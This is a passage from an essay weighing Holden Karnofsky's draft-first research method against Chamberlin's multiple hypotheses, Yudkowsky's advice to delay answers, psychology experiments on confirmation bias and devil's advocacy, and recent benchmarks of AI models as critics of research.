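T. C. Chamberlin, a geologist and university president, gave the classic warning about early theories in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture printed in *Science* in 1890. He thought people start to feel affection for a theory as soon as they come up with an original explanation that seems satisfactory. They still call the theory tentative, but it is "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative". Without noticing, they dwell on the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't. Eventually it becomes what Chamberlin called a ruling theory, which controls what they look for and how they interpret what they find.

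Chamberlin also objected to collecting facts while avoiding theories. Some reformers had tried this, and he thought it took the life out of research. He preferred the "working hypothesis", which a researcher uses to suggest lines of inquiry that will establish facts. Karnofsky defends his first draft in a similar way, saying it is more about raising questions to investigate than about trying to be right. But Chamberlin warned that a working hypothesis can become a ruling theory "with the utmost ease". Even if it doesn't, the researcher may follow one line of inquiry and neglect others that are just as important.

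His remedy was to think of every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all, like a parent with no favorite. He used the basins of the Great Lakes as an example. Rivers had cut valleys there before the ice came, glaciers had dug them deeper, and the earth's crust had sagged beneath the ice. A geologist who set out to prove any one of these explanations could find good evidence for it and stop, without asking how much the others had contributed.

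Karnofsky gets part of this protection by switching sides, since he favors each answer in turn. But he started from two extremes, and neither of his first two drafts contained the view he ended up with, that violence rose early and fell later. A researcher who followed Chamberlin might have listed that view from the start, if he had thought of it.

Chamberlin conceded a drawback that matters to anyone who learns by writing, which is that nobody can put more than one line of thought into words at a time. He suspected that people who got used to thinking along several lines would become taciturn, and worried that they would waver or spend too long on fine differences when a quick decision would do. A draft that defends one answer is much easier to write, and to attack, than a draft that develops four. A reasonable compromise is to defend one answer and keep a short list of its rivals at the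 top of the page. Christiano works somewhat like this, with a "stable" of possible strategies and possible stories about how each could fail.

### Waiting before answering

In *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, advises people to delay their first answer. He takes this advice from the psychologist Norman Maier, who got better solutions from groups by telling them to discuss a problem as thoroughly as possible before anyone suggested one. Maier had noticed that people become attached to what they have proposed, and that the group then discusses only the merits of those proposals.

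Yudkowsky adds that a decision is only as good as the thinking that produced it, however many arguments a person comes up with afterward. Someone who can guess what their answer will be half a second after hearing the question has had only half a second to think intelligently. He also thinks an idea that has gotten into someone's head will probably take far too much evidence to get out again, so being willing to drop it once the evidence refutes it isn't enough.

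This is a direct objection to step 3, though the two writers are partly talking about different lengths of time. Yudkowsky says even half a minute would be an improvement, and Karnofsky reads for much longer than that before his first draft. Karnofsky also says he always seems to have a guess, whether or not he wants one. If other people are like this, advice to hold off comes too late, and they need to know what to do with the guess.

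A commenter on Yudkowsky's post learned a way to avoid getting attached to early solutions in a course on TRIZ, a problem-solving technique. The course advised writing them down without pursuing or rejecting them, and using them to examine the problem further. Karnofsky also writes his guess down, but he then defends it aggressively, and the defense is what would make him attached to it. His draft might raise most of the same questions without the defense, though he found the gaps in his case partly by trying to make it.

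Karnofsky's main objection to studying both sides first is that the reading could go on forever. Another comment on *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* addresses a similar worry about "analysis paralysis" by distinguishing how much time to spend on a problem from how to divide that time. Holding off is mostly advice about how to divide it. A writer with forty hours could spend the first five working out what the question involves and still start drafting that week. This avoids endless reading, but it doesn't address Karnofsky's other point, that he couldn't see which disputes mattered until he had written down a claim.

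### Objections that hurt

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Avoiding Your Belief's Real Weak Points*, argues that when people attack their own beliefs, they choose the places where they already know the defense. His example is Modern Orthodox Judaism, which he had left. Believers might wonder how God could have created the world in seven days if the universe is 13.7 billion years old, and then recite the comfortable answer that the story is a metaphor. They are much less likely to dwell on God killing the firstborn sons of Egypt, although they hear that story every year.

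Yudkowsky recommends deliberately thinking about whatever hurts the most. He also suggests asking what smart people who disagree would say to your first and second replies, because people tend to stop at the first comforting answer.

Karnofsky looks for weak points by asking whether he has properly examined both sides. This finds gaps in his knowledge rather than objections that are painful to consider, so it suits a subject he has only just taken up, where few objections are painful. It also makes him go through the whole draft instead of relying on whatever comes to mind. But he has to judge for himself whether he might change his mind, and someone who avoids thinking about an objection may sincerely believe that it wouldn't change his. This risk is probably greater when a writer has a reputation at stake, which is closer to Karnofsky's situation in his "most important century" series than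 in his work on hunter-gatherers.

Yudkowsky argued against playing devil's advocate in *Against Devil's Advocacy* (2008). When he was a child, his father told him that some claims are hard to disprove even though there are no good arguments for them, and gave the example of a chocolate cake a foot across in the asteroid belt. Yudkowsky immediately replied that if anyone ever invents a time machine, some prankster will go back and put the cake there, because it is a classic example of a bad hypothesis. He realized that he could argue for anything on request, and that this wasn't real thinking, because real thinking can force a person into an answer he doesn't like. A devil's advocate can also avoid the arguments that make him nervous and then congratulate himself for having done his duty.

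This applies to Karnofsky, who plays a role both when he attacks his draft and when he switches sides. Benjamin Pollack makes a related complaint about Saffo's slogan, which SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo* quotes. Pollack prefers "genuine opinions, thoughtfully presented" and wants people to think until they believe what they are about to say.

Karnofsky can fairly reply that he argues the opposite side in full. The argument for the cake was invented without research and led to none. When Karnofsky reversed his draft, he went looking for real evidence, such as a 1986 survey of foraging societies, whose findings he couldn't choose in advance. Some of what he found counted against the side he was arguing. He also watches his own reactions as he argues, to find out what he really doubts.

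Yudkowsky's point about nervousness still holds despite this reply, because someone could do weeks of honest research for the other side and still avoid the one argument that threatens their own view. Karnofsky says that it is hard to notice when his hypothesis has changed and to stay open to radical changes of direction, and he doesn't claim to be as good at this as he could be.

### Two questions of fact

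Much of this disagreement depends on whether an early answer biases the search that follows. Chamberlin and Yudkowsky expect the bias to be strong and hard to notice. Saffo and Karnofsky count on a determined attack to correct it. If the attack works, drafting early does little harm and saves a lot of reading, but otherwise the writer will look in the wrong places and believe the search was thorough.

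Authors may mostly find the weaknesses they can already answer and miss the real ones. If so, Karnofsky should bring in other people long before step 8. Saffo, Chamberlin, Christiano and Nanda argue largely from their own experience, and someone who was wrong about how well his method worked might recommend it just as warmly.

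## Whether writers can find the flaws in their own drafts

Nobody appears to have tested Karnofsky's whole method by comparing people who draft early and attack the draft with people who spend the same hours reading first. Psychologists have tested several of its parts separately, mostly in short sessions on problems the participants had no stake in. The results support attacking a draft, but they give less support for relying on the author to do it alone.

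### Naming a suspect early

In the experiment closest to steps 3 and 4, *Prime Suspect* (2009), Barbara O'Brien gave people a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect early on. Those people remembered more of the facts that pointed to their suspect, and they wanted to aim more of the remaining investigation at that person. So an early answer biased the search, as Chamberlin and Yudkowsky would have predicted. The bias shrank when O'Brien also asked people why their suspect might be the wrong one, but asking them to name additional suspects didn't help.

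This result is fairly encouraging for Karnofsky's method, which always follows the early answer with an attack on it. It is less encouraging for Chamberlin's remedy of keeping several hypotheses, though naming two more suspects takes a minute and Chamberlin wanted geologists to develop every explanation properly. O'Brien's participants worked from a short file that somebody else had put together, while Karnofsky chooses his own reading for months, so a bias in what he looks for can grow much more. He also attacks his draft many times, and the participants did this only once.

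In *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions* (2001), Eva Jonas and colleagues asked people to make a preliminary decision and then choose what to read from articles for and against it. People preferred articles that supported their decision, and the preference was stronger when they chose and read one article at a time than when they picked everything from a list at the start. A writer who alternates between reading and revising is also choosing articles one at a time. It may help to choose the next five things to read together, and to check how many of them argue against the draft.

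William Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled 91 studies of this kind, with nearly 8,000 participants, in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*. On average, people preferred material that agreed with them, a moderate effect of 0.36 standard deviations. The preference reversed when the unwelcome material was useful for something they were trying to do. This may be the best evidence for switching sides. When Karnofsky set out to make the best case for hunter-gatherer life, the evidence against his first draft became the material he needed. But the evidence against his second draft then became unwelcome, so switching only works if he keeps doing it.

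### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, compared two instructions for reducing bias. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it didn't. With no special instructions, students rated the study that supported their side as better done and came away with more extreme views. Telling them to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. Students showed much less bias when they were told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

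In a second experiment, people had to find out whether somebody had a particular personality, and they tended to choose questions that would make the person seem to have it. Considering the opposite again reduced this tendency more than trying to be fair did.

This suggests that in step 4 a writer should ask a specific question about each piece of evidence instead of resolving to be tough on the draft. Nanda came to a similar conclusion about skepticism in his own field. When Karnofsky first skimmed Pinker's critics and found them short of data, he could have asked whether he would have called the same articles hand-wavy if they had argued that hunter-gatherers were violent. The students, though, had the two studies in front of them, so they didn't have to think of an objection or search for a study they had never heard of, which is most of the work in step 5.

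In a study closer to writing a second draft, *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of them then had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by about 4%. Averaging barely reduced the error for students who simply guessed again.

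Even that small advantage is in dispute. Chris White and John Antonakis (2013) reanalyzed the data and pointed out that people who just guess again often repeat their first number, in which case averaging can't help. Using measures that didn't depend on how often this happened, they found that both groups had improved equally. Herzog and Hertwig defended their result in a reply. Later evidence is more favorable to the general idea. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (2022), Philippe Van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić reported five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people. The average of two estimates was more accurate when people made the second from the perspective of someone they often disagree with than when they just guessed again or took the perspective of someone they usually agree with.

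Averaging produces the benefit in these studies. If the right date is 1750, guesses of 1700 and 1780 average to 1740, which is closer than either. Karnofsky doesn't average his drafts, and it is hard to see how he could average "life has always gotten better" with "farming ruined everything". He does something a little like averaging when he compares how he feels about the best arguments for each side. But switching sides can replace one error with another, and the experiments don't support treating the second draft as better than the first.

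### When objections run out

Asking for too many objections can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, told people how a historical conflict had ended and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Two are easy to think of, but people who had to list ten found it hard and came to see the actual outcome as more inevitable. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many alternatives.

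Karnofsky listed three weak points for his first draft, so missing flaws was less of a problem at that stage. The bigger problem is step 8, which starts once he finds the draft hard to tear apart. A draft can feel hard to attack because it is sound, but also because the writer is tired of it or has read so much on one side that no objections come to mind. Karnofsky's hardness test is a better guide because it is based on how many hours a critic would need to tear the draft apart, though the writer still has to guess the number.

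The people in this study spent minutes on their lists, while a writer can return to a draft a week later with something new to read, which should weaken the effect. When writers note "I can't find anything else", it would also be useful to record when they last looked and how hard.

### Arguments that seem to be someone else's

People are much better at criticizing their own work when they don't know it is theirs. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues showed this by having participants solve simple logic problems and write down a reason for each answer. The participants then saw answers and reasons attributed to other people and judged the reasons, but for one problem, the answer and reason were their own.

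Many participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written a few minutes before. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid, so they weren't just being contrary.

So people had the ability to see the flaw and hadn't used it. That is encouraging for step 4, because it means the author often doesn't need to know more to criticize the draft better. It also suggests that rereading the draft the same afternoon is a poor way to find its flaws. After three months on a draft, a writer can't forget who wrote it, but could leave a section for some weeks or swap drafts with a colleague. It is unclear how far either would reproduce the effect, because the problems each had one right answer that took a minute to check, unlike the question of whether hunter-gatherers were happy.

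### Playing a role and meaning it

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers asked whether a devil's advocate can replace somebody who really disagrees. They put either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate into group discussions. In one version, the group knew that the devil's advocate already believed the assigned position. The sincere dissenter led people to think of more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates did. The same arguments apparently help less when everyone knows that somebody was assigned to make them.

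In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and looked at what the groups chose to read. In some groups everyone had privately preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking out information that supported their favorite option.

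Both studies are about groups, and a writer attacking a draft alone isn't trying to persuade a group. Still, they fit Yudkowsky's complaint that a devil's advocate can argue the other side without taking it seriously. If Karnofsky can get three hours of someone else's time, he should probably ask a person who thinks the draft is wrong rather than a friend who would have to pretend to disagree.

In the eight steps, the writer involves other people late, but in *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky recommends bothering a colleague throughout, ideally one with experience of similar work. The writer might admit that the arguments for some point are turning out weak, or that they dread the next section and can't say why. Karnofsky thinks writers get attached to a draft they have only imagined, and find it hard to see their work with fresh eyes while its goal keeps changing. He also recommends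 showing someone the outline before filling it in, and getting them to agree that the piece would be valuable if every point in it held up.

This answers much of the case for bringing people in before step 8. But the check-ins are mostly about whether the work is making progress, and a manager who wants the project finished won't necessarily say that the main claim is false. Karnofsky notes that these conversations can make people feel very vulnerable and need a nonjudgmental listener. Such a listener is a sensible choice for keeping a writer going, but may be a poor substitute for a real opponent for the same reason.

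When nobody is available to comment, Karnofsky suggests imagining an outsider who interrupts with comments, which he thinks can bring some of the benefits of a real person's feedback. Van de Calseyde and Efendić's result gives this some support, particularly if the writer tends to disagree with the imagined outsider. Nemeth's result is a reason not to expect too much from it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project about judging research, offers some evidence on what a short conversation can do. AI safety researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. Before the conversations, a researcher's preferences matched those of people in another pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, the figure was 68%, counting only judgments that people held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a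 technique would work, but others arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct.

According to a reply in the online discussion of *TASTE*, agreement on judgments that people held with medium or weak confidence stayed around chance even after the conversations. Agreement also doesn't mean they were right, since two people can talk each other into a shared mistake, though they would have less reason to agree with a pair they had never spoken to.

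### What readers say

Readers' comments on Karnofsky's essay express enthusiasm more often than they report results. Two years after first seeing the essay, one reader still thought the method looked good on paper but hadn't tried it, despite meaning to all that time. Another said the three essays on research and writing applied directly to their own work and confirmed some of what they were already doing. A third, who had wanted to learn by writing for a while, was glad to have an outline so they wouldn't have to wonder whether their process was any good.

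A reader who described themselves as extremely open to new ideas worried about changing their mind almost endlessly, since each round of research would turn up a more subtle case for one side or the other. None of the experiments lasts long enough to test this. Karnofsky's own changes of headline suggest that the problem is real, but his later versions were also narrower and more detailed, so he wasn't just going back and forth between the same two answers. A writer who is going back and forth can stop and publish the disagreement.

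One reader had worked somewhere like a think tank, where colleagues spent much of their time fiercely criticizing each other's writing. The reader missed this, had found almost nobody elsewhere who wanted to argue that way, and thought doing it alone was slow and maybe less fun. This is one person's memory of a job they liked, but it fits the experiments. People who tried the method and gave up are also less likely to comment.

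### AI systems as critics

At step 4, a writer can get objections from an AI system within minutes, and can ask again after every revision. AI systems have been able to raise some reasonable objections for years. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, comment on scientific papers. About 31% of its points on papers from the Nature journals matched one a human reviewer had raised, about the same rate of overlap as between two human reviewers. Of 308 researchers who saw its comments on their own papers, 57% found them helpful or very helpful.

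Finding a flaw and judging whether it matters are different skills, and current models have trouble with the second. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one planted flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. A model saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the versions in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% on 1,858 pairs.

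Many of the errors came from misjudging a flaw the model had noticed. One model called it a red flag that the tampered design left certain failures out of a win rate, but when it saw the same two designs in the other order, it praised the exclusion for solving the problem perfectly. An older model, Opus 4.6, was right in both orders only 43% of the time. Yet when it was right in just one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases. Models also mistook detail for rigor, assumed that common practices were sound, or criticized both designs without working out which problem was decisive.

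Writers normally don't have a sounder version of their draft to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each design alone, every model did worse than when it could compare the two versions, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was again the best, giving the sound version a higher score 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures are a bit hard to apply to ordinary use. The researchers removed pairs that their panel of models found easy, which lowers the scores, but real drafts have several flaws that interact, which may make them harder to judge. Some of the models' mistakes may also not be mistakes. Reviewers with graduate training judged about 86% of the pairs valid. For most of the pairs they rejected or found ambiguous, they agreed that the method had changed but not that it was clearly worse, which suggests that people also have trouble telling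 whether a change is a flaw.

Finding flaws is harder when the choice is between two whole plans and nobody has planted a flaw in either. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs where the researchers had a strong preference, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so 60% is not clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5, which had done well on *Tampered ML*, scored near chance, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

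The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. A commenter pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments with a colleague and the models hadn't, and the reply conceded that "pairs of researchers, after a discussion stage" would more accurately describe who had won. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so neither side had given a considered opinion. The researchers' preferences also counted as the right answers, though they might be wrong.

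Models may do better when they can try things out. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had a model design successive experiments on eight open-ended research tasks while a second AI system wrote the code and reported the results. They measured how much computing the model needed to match an expert's score. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now leads this benchmark, though he mentions serious criticisms of it and a possible leak. He doesn't expect research judgment to hold AI systems back for long. But a writer on prehistoric violence can't run an experiment to see which objection mattered most.

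Telling a model to be harsher has mixed effects. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound when given a standard prompt, but it approved every sound one. With an aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals and approved 74.4% of the sound ones. This was an improvement overall, as the average of the two rates rose from 53% to 65%. But the model now rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals, and a writer who believed all those rejections would waste a lot of time.

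It is more useful to ask for a review that sorts problems by how serious they are. Models in *Tampered ML* chose better when they had separate reviews of this kind, even if they weren't told that one design had a planted flaw. The writer can then ask how each objection would affect the conclusion if it were correct, and check the evidence before accepting it, because the models could argue persuasively for the wrong design. The writer still has to do step 5, and also has trouble judging the draft impartially. For now, AI systems are more useful for adding to the list of weak points than for choosing which one to spend the next month on.
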